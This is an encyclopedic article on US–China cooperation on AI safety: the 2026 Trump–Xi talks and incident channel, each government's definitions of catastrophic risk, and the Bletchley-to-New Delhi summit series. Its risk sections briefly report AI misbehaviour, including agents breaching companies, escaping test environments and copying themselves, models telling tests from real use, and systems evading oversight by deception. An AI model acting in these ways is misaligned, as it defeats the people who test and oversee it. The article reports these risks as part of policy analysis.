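# US–China cooperation on AI safety and the place of catastrophic risk in summit diplomacy

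## The two countries, the two kinds of summit and the questions in dispute

US–China cooperation on AI safety is the effort by governments, companies and researchers in the United States and China to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence together, or at least to warn each other about them. It includes official talks, agreements between the two presidents, work inside larger international meetings, and contacts among scientists. Much of the argument concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the lasting loss of human control. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a line of communication for serious incidents. The two governments are also competing hard to lead in AI.

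### Why these two countries

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, write software, search other software for security flaws and answer questions about virology, so its developer cannot foresee every use at release. Building one takes a huge number of advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and scarce specialists. Few organizations have all of this, and most that do are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI) or Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai).

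The strongest publicly available models are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail them by some months. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. If a dangerous ability appears in an American laboratory, it will therefore probably appear in a Chinese one within a year or so, and possibly become publicly available soon after. Rules that bind developers in only one country would leave much of the problem unaddressed, at least while the gap stays this small.

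In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun calls the two countries the "two leading AI powers". Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) records a similar description in September from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Any global approach to AI safety depends on these two countries, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). That seems right for frontier models, though other places hold important parts of the supply chain. Both countries' AI industries rely on chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for instance, which is one reason export controls (rules limiting the sale of advanced chips and related technology to another country) affect every conversation about safety.

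Since September 2026 the Trump administration has officially called AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Trump says "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a State Department cable that extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. The new name can mislead newcomers, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean only AI far beyond human ability. An "SI incident" in an American document may involve an ordinary model.

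### Two kinds of summit

The AI summit series began in November 2023, when Britain invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits. The meetings deal only with AI. Dozens of governments attend, the host chooses the theme, and the meetings usually produce a declaration that each government may sign or refuse. The series has no permanent secretariat and no authority over participants, so its emphasis can shift a lot from one host to the next.

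A leaders' meeting, by contrast, brings together the presidents of the United States and China, and AI is one of many issues on the agenda. The Chinese government's list of eight results from the September meeting, published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes one on AI. The others include Iran's nuclear program, a $30 billion reciprocal tariff cut, drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, summarizes an analysis of the May meeting by the center's Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi. They found that trade had dominated the headlines while the deeper disputes over technology stayed unresolved.

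A leaders' meeting has authority because both leaders can instruct their whole governments, and a sentence they agree on can set officials to work the following week. The analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) made roughly this case for the September meeting. They said it brought no major breakthrough but established working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

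AI also comes up in forums that belong to neither category. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that world leaders discussed it at the United Nations General Assembly shortly before Xi's September visit. China runs the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, according to Asia Times. The American government, by contrast, has asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI at all.

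### Tracks, readouts and the force of a promise

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials speaking for their governments, as in the AI dialogue that the two presidents established in September 2026. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, as in the meetings on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Track 1.5 talks mix private experts with officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. Officials have to speak carefully because they can commit their governments. Private experts can't, which leaves them free to raise ideas that no ministry would yet endorse.

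After a leaders' meeting, each government publishes its own account, called a readout, and includes what suits it. No neutral party writes a common record. In its readout of the May 14 meeting, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Trump praised Xi as "a great leader" and included a warning to the American side to "exercise extra caution" over Taiwan.

Comparing the two readouts is the best way to find out what the governments settled. For September, the American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI and the matching Chinese passage agree closely on a dialogue about risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents. Those points are about as firm as an unsigned agreement can be. The two texts differ on what to call the technology.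 The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the English version of the Chinese release uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This claim deserves more caution because it is one participant's summary of a private conversation, given to an American audience.

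An omission from a readout is hard to interpret. On September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The Chinese account of the talks listed AI among the subjects but left out the proposal, as Stanciuc noted. Yet within a week the Chinese government had announced an incident channel on its own initiative.

The form of an agreement matters as much as its wording:

- A declaration is a joint text in which governments state shared views or aims. The documents from the AI summit series are of this kind.
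- A political commitment is a promise to do something specific, without legal force. A government that breaks it pays in reputation and in whatever the other side does next.
- A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. In the United States a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, although presidents also conclude binding executive agreements without that vote.

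The categories overlap, since a declaration can contain political commitments. A promise can also have influence without legal force. Western governments and Soviet dissidents invoked the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 for years, although it was not legally binding. Nothing the United States and China have agreed on AI is a treaty, and the American side seems to want it that way. Bessent presented the incident channel as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

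### Who speaks for each government

The US Treasury leads the American side, which is slightly unusual for talks on AI safety. One reason is that Bessent was already running the economic talks with China. Another is probably Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to a limited group in spring 2026. Its abilities drew attention to weaknesses in computer networks. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports remarks from May in which Bessent described Treasury work with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they patched their vulnerabilities. He came to AI risk partly as the official responsible for a banking system that such a model might help someone attack.

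Bessent's counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two met on September 20, along with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang, in space JPMorgan had lent them at its Manhattan headquarters. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchange on AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. This arrangement gives AI a working channel that both presidents watch. It also ties the subject to a trade relationship that could deteriorate for reasons unrelated to safety, and it puts finance and trade officials in charge of largely technical questions.

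Other offices handle parts of the issue. Greer kept chip export controls out of the September talks, and Bessent has said that the Commerce Department decides on licenses for chip sales. China's foreign ministry does much of the public explaining. Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed reporters on the September visit, and The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported his statement that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The two militaries hold separate talks, and in September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

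Each country also has a body that tests AI models, though the two differ. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works through voluntary standards and agreements rather than regulation. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. Its staff also examine Chinese models, and recent NIST items concern GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

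China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that Chinese universities and research institutes launched in February 2025. Its members, which include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do the testing. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This structure could matter for such an exchange because the Chinese government, unlike the American government, has no obvious office to send and would have to choose one.

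### Main events, 2023–2026

- November 1–2, 2023: Britain hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park; the United States and China both sign its declaration.
- November 15, 2023: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi meet in Woodside, California, and agree to hold government talks on AI.
- May 14, 2024: American and Chinese officials hold those talks in Geneva.
- May 21–22, 2024: South Korea and Britain co-host the second AI summit, in Seoul.
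- November 16, 2024: Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- February 10–11, 2025: France hosts the third AI summit, in Paris.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth AI summit, in New Delhi.
- May 14, 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing; they agree during the visit to open a government dialogue on AI.
- September 24, 2026: Trump and Xi meet at the White House and agree on the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
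- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of November 18–19.
- December 2026: The United States is due to host the G20 leaders' summit.

### Three questions in dispute

People who think catastrophic risk should come first at summits point out that some harms cannot be undone and that very few governments have frontier developers to restrain. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, argued that Mythos had increased worries in both capitals about cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and that the two governments needed a real dialogue on such models. Other governments care more about access to AI or about harms already happening, and some people find the catastrophic scenarios too speculative to deserve a president's limited time. The disagreement is largely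 about how likely the worst outcomes are and how soon they could arrive, but two people with the same estimate can still disagree about whether a summit is a useful place to act on it.

People divide along less predictable lines over how safety relates to competition. Trump wrote before the September meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China. Yet when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, pointed to the apparent paradox of an American president siding with Beijing against restraint while both governments agreed to talk about risk. This is less of a paradox if some precautions set a developer back more than others. Testing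 a model before release, or telling a rival about an accident, may barely slow a developer down, while pausing development could lose it the lead. People who disagree about whether safety and competition conflict often do so because one side is thinking of a pause and the other of testing.

Observers also disagree about whether the two countries can cooperate at all. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described a fierce rivalry that included accusations of AI theft, but also experts who saw room to work together on cybersecurity and crisis management. Bessent has said he doubts there would be any talks if China were ahead, which implies that cooperation depends on an American lead. Lizzi C. Lee, also of the Asia Society, told DigiChina that Chinese officials fear American firms will build powerful hacking tools, deny China access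 to them, and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed, which suggests that China has its own motive to cooperate. Shared exposure of that kind might be enough to sustain warnings, since a government can use a warning without much trust in the sender. Limits on what each side may build would be harder to sustain, because each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

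## What Washington and Beijing mean by catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, but there is no agreed threshold for how large. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on anything as precise as the definition in California's 2025 law on frontier models, which requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Those thresholds are low compared with the thousands or millions of deaths that many people in this debate have in mind, but two officials could apply them and get the same answer.

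Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. It covers only human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. A government can prepare seriously for such a pandemic while believing that talk of extinction is absurd.

Ordinary product safety concerns smaller failures, such as a chatbot giving one patient bad medical advice. Security against an adversary concerns hostile people, such as spies who steal a model or an army that uses one. A government could guard its models perfectly against spies and still deploy one that nobody can control.

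### The main kinds

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the closest thing to a shared scientific account. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The nominators included China but not the United States, although many researchers at American universities took part.

Misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI by a person, group or state. Bengio and colleagues report a competition in which an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing laboratory work still holds novices back.

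Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for it: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it somewhere with enough access to do harm. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

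The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and it judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities partly because agents failed at long tasks. That reason quickly became outdated. The length of task an agent could manage had been doubling about every seven months, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that rogue agents had breached companies by the summer of 2026. Such breaches still fall far short of a lasting loss of control. But models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

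A military accident is a third kind of catastrophe. An AI system might misread a radar track, for instance, and draw two governments into a war neither wanted. The report has no chapter on this, though it may be the danger that most obviously requires both Washington and Beijing to act.

System-wide failure happens when many organizations depend on the same technology and one fault spreads among them. Bengio and colleagues use the similar term "systemic risks" for effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm in general. Bengio and colleagues come closer to describing system-wide failure when they discuss resilience. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. A fault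 in a model that banks, hospitals and power companies all relied on could spread in a similar way, and probably much faster.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to choose between them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it both ways in the full title of a Chinese national standard, which starts with "Cybersecurity Technology" and goes on to "Basic Safety Requirements". The translators' introduction to CSET's version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes the standard's aim as improving both safety and security.

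Washington and Beijing can agree to the same sentence and mean different things by it. An American official who reads "AI safety" may think of a model that deceives its testers. A Chinese official reading the same clause in Chinese may think of that too, along with data leaks, foreign hacking and online content that threatens the Communist Party's rule. Both could sign in good faith and disagree later, perhaps when Beijing reported a foreign chatbot's rumors about its leaders as a safety incident and Washington regarded them only as speech.

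The ambiguity also affects translation from English into Chinese. Since 2025, American officials have replaced "safety" with "security". English speakers hear a change of policy, but the change may be lost in translation.

Drafters can avoid most of this ambiguity by naming events instead of categories. For example, "A model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen" is hard to misread in either language. The September agreement to discuss AI's "risks and benefits" does not depend on the word *anquan*, but leaves each side to decide what counts as a risk.

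### China's framework and what Xi has promised

China's most comprehensive official document on these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025. A technical standards body and a computer emergency body published it, with contributions from Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the framework, from lost jobs to weapons of mass destruction.

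On weapons, the drafters warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", meaning that extremists could learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. That is misuse in the terms used here, but a reader searching the English text for "loss of control" could easily take it for a warning about runaway AI. The drafters' remedy is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data.

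Control over AI itself comes separately, at the top of an appendix of principles. Under these principles, developers should build in human control at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority", and should have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

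A circuit breaker works only while the developer runs the model, so it could not stop downloaded copies of China's open-weight models. The framework acknowledges that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes better assessment of flaws that spread from open models, a response Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

The framework is not binding, but it feeds into standards, and the Chinese system tends to turn such guidance into binding rules faster than the American one. The drafters proposed grading AI systems by level of intelligence, nature of use and scale of use. Ten days after publication, the standards body invited organizations to help write a formal standard for that grading.

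The rules that already bind Chinese companies mostly concern content. Measures in force since 2023 require a company offering a public chatbot to keep it from producing material that incites subversion of state power. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks but does not limit the capabilities of frontier models.

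At the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The Chinese readout, as quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), includes a similar sentence, "AI must be kept under human control".

Taken literally, this commits Xi to very little. He did not name a test that a model must pass, an ability that should stop a release, or an official who could halt one. He also did not say which humans should have control. For the party, as Sheehan and Singer point out, AI that escapes human control has also escaped the party's control. A Chinese leader can therefore use the phrase sincerely while thinking as much about censorship as about runaway AI.

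The phrase is still useful to people who want more. Chinese scientists who argue for shutdown tests can cite their president, and American negotiators can ask what he thinks the words require. Framework 2.0 would be a reasonable place to look for an answer first.

### The American move from safety to security

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A few months later the federal testing body replaced "safety" with "standards" in its name.

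The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It contained nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). One aim was to find and remove what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "onerous regulations". But the administration kept much of the concern about catastrophe and now treated it as a matter of national security. The plan assigned federal testers to examine whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

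Current federal policy on frontier models rests on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability and decide what level of ability should count as dangerous.
2. The director of the National Security Agency determines whether a model has reached that level, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
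3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose partners for early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

Developers participate voluntarily, and the order expressly rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The larger limitation is probably that the tests measure hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that reliably resisted shutdown, would not become "covered" unless it was also good at hacking.

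The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would directly affect any joint testing with China.

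On September 29, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and defined the new term as whatever American law already defines as AI, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. His science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Agencies were still using the term inconsistently in December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

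Under the order, American officials have no separate word for what researchers call superintelligence. Giella quoted a warning about such systems from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (AI that keeps improving itself without limits).

Trump often dismisses the danger. Stan reports that in September he called AI fears a hoax, told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology, and wrote on the day of Xi's visit, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Trump's officials agreed that same week to talk with China about AI's risks.

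Neither the talks nor the June order restricts developers who do not volunteer, so both are compatible with Trump's objection to curbs. He has also shown some unease about the technology, saying in December that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people should be a little careful, as Giella reported.

The remark about the Justice Department describes a real policy. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but it does much less to stop a foreign government, an AI agent that causes harm without being instructed to, or a pandemic that has already begun.

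### Four test cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. The answers below are inferences from each government's policies and public statements, and officials on either side might dispute some of them.

| Case | Would Washington count it? | Would Beijing count it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model finds software flaws at scale | Yes; the June order is mainly about this | Yes, especially if the model is American |
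| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Yes, but the June order sets no threshold for it | Yes, but the framework's safeguards are not binding |
| An agent leaves its test environment | Partly; clearly if it then hacks someone | Yes on paper, as a loss of human control |
| AI content threatens political stability | No | Yes, as a matter of *anquan* covered by binding rules |

AI that can find software flaws is the most urgent case for both governments. It is also an awkward one, because each wants this ability for its own defenders and intelligence services and fears mostly that the other will have it. Warning the rival about a dangerous model would also reveal how capable that model is.

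Washington and Beijing can agree more easily about the risk of AI helping someone develop a pathogen, because a pandemic would cross borders and neither government gains if a terrorist group learns to start one. Their definitions of this risk match almost exactly, so it would be a good choice if negotiators wanted to define one danger in a single shared sentence.

An agent's escape from its test environment matters as a sign that the developer's controls failed, even though, like a near miss in aviation, it usually causes no catastrophe. The American approach would pick up a break-in that resulted from the escape, but could miss a case in which the agent only copied itself to another server. The Chinese framework covers that failure in principle, though it is unclear who would have to report it or to whom.

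Political content divides the two governments most. A Chinese official could argue that disorder has killed enormous numbers of people in the country's past, so a technology that could stir up unrest is a grave danger. But this argument would cover almost any criticism of the government. Washington has taken an interest in content too. A July 2025 order bars federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases", but it applies only to the government's own use, and nobody presents it as protection against mass death.

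### Whether either government acts on the risk

The United States is ahead on testing. It has agreements with leading developers, a classified method for measuring hacking ability and an intelligence agency to apply it. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind. But American secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to assess the quality of the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

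China is ahead of the United States on binding rules, though these mainly concern content. Its regulators can already require a company to pass an assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, so they could add tests for weapons or loss of control without creating a new procedure. Enforcement would be difficult. The CSET translators doubted that the stricter parts of the national standard could be enforced, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

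Washington has moved away from binding rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what the White House called inconsistent and costly state laws. In September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton now leads a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI. Trump's announcement listed American leadership first among its purposes and mentioned protecting Americans' interests only in general terms.

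There is little evidence on what either government spends. The June order gave officials 30 days to see whether existing grant programs had funds for AI that detects vulnerabilities, which suggests that no large new budget had been set aside. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, pays for work on safer software, and Bengio and colleagues describe a government competition to build AI that secures critical programs. Both efforts again concern cybersecurity. Framework 2.0 came with no budget.

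Each government has done the most about AI catastrophes that resemble something it already feared, hacking in Washington's case and political disorder in Beijing's. Both have done much less about loss of control over AI systems. They may still take that risk seriously, since a government can believe in a danger without knowing what to do about it, and researchers still disagree about which tests would reveal this one.

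Some evidence suggests that Beijing's concern about catastrophic risk is more than diplomatic posturing. China released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week, and the first version had already led to standards inside China. Sheehan and Singer therefore think its main audience is Chinese officials and developers. However, the framework has an official English translation, and a Chinese official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* stressed its value for international cooperation. Even if the concern is sincere, Beijing gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice, according to Sheehan and Singer.

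The June order offers similar evidence about Washington. It came from an administration that dislikes regulating AI, and most of its instructions are to American agencies, so it is unlikely to have been meant to impress a foreign audience. The cut from 90 days of access to 30 suggests that the White House was willing to ask developers for only a limited delay, even for the danger it takes most seriously.

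## How the international AI summits have treated catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk was the reason for the first international AI summit, but by the fourth, 27 months later, it had disappeared from the governments' joint text. The subject faded even though AI models became far more capable in that time, mostly because each new host wanted something else from the meeting and because the American government had little patience for it from January 2025.

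### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. Its purpose was to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). This focus left out most complaints about AI at the time, such as bias in hiring software. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted Britain to be the place where governments dealt with the most powerful models, and he invited China over objections from members of his own party.

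*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is still the strongest joint text in the summit series. In it, the participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They said this harm might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for loss of control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

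The governments' promises were much weaker than their warning. They said they would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write their own policies and support an international network of safety research. They also agreed to meet again in 2024, which was the only promise with a date, and they did. On the risks of frontier models, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which left each government to decide whether to act at all.

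Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the declaration. It is the only text from the summit series that uses the word "catastrophic", so this is the only time the two governments have both accepted that word at an AI summit.

China had agreed to the summit's description of the risks but had no role in the first attempt to address them. On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, and China is not among them. This is probably because the discussion was about companies giving officials access to unreleased models, and few governments would want a rival present for that.

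### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain dropped "Safety" from the title and called the second meeting the AI Seoul Summit. Safety became one of three priorities, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Even so, the ministers produced the most exact description of severe risk in the series. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they described two abilities that could make a model severely dangerous:

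- The model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons.
- The model could have a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.

A laboratory can test for both of these, at least roughly, but not for "catastrophic harm". The ministers did not include hacking, the ability at the center of Trump's June 2026 order. They also wrote only about weapons in the hands of non-state actors, so their definition excluded a government's own use of AI in a weapons program.

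They then promised to work on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The statement that governments signed there nine months later contains no thresholds.

The ministerial statement lists 27 countries and the European Union, including the United States but not China. Brazil and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley, are also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China also did not sign the separate declaration by national leaders, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic history of British AI policy. The declaration's signatories were the same ten countries and the European Union that had agreed the Bletchley statement on testing, so Beijing may have seen little reason to add its name to a project that others had designed.

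The companies made the most specific promise in Seoul. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Korean firms Naver and Samsung, and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each company undertook to do the following:

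1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, with examples.
3. Explain how it would keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not do so.
5. Publish all this in a safety framework by the summit in France.

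The fourth item is remarkable for competing businesses to agree to, because a company that followed it would have to give up a product while its rivals carried on. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds. A company can take advice from its government and outside experts, but nobody can overrule it. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explained why.

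### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the series again and, with India as co-chair, held the AI Action Summit on February 10–11. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) sets out six priorities, starting with wider access to AI and including jobs, energy use and the danger of a few companies dominating the market. The word "safe" appears in a list of adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure". The signatories commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they named was to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation.

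China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The official Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, and Business Standard (2025) gave the same count at the time. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* puts the total at 61 countries, still without the United States or Britain, so three more countries must have joined soon afterwards.

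Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris on February 11 is the nearest thing to an American explanation. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also criticized European rules on online content and privacy, promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias, and warned governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes. He did not name China in that passage, but the reference was clear because a Chinese vice premier was attending the summit.

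Vance reasonably argued that safety rules can protect large companies from small competitors, because only the large ones can afford to comply. He asked his audience to consider whether an established firm calling for regulation had the public's interests in mind or its own. But this complaint did not fit the Paris statement, which contained no rules and barely mentioned safety. The American objection makes more sense as a refusal to endorse global governance of AI, which the signatories endorsed in general terms.

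Britain's reasons were almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. This is consistent with Britain's decision, three days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and direct it towards crime, cyberattacks and weapons. Britain, which had started the summit series, apparently thought there was too little in the Paris text about severe dangers. Some critics suspected that it was simply following Washington, which may be part of the explanation.

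### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was by far the largest of the four. Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) is organized around seven themes, including skills, science, energy and access to computing. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, but "safety" and "risk" never appear. Instead, governments noted that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remained important and recognized the value of "industry-led voluntary measures".

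When India planned the summit, it called the relevant theme "Safe and Trusted AI", but this became "Secure and Trusted AI" in the declaration. The change matches the American preference for "security" that began in 2025, and it may have been one of the concessions needed for an American endorsement.

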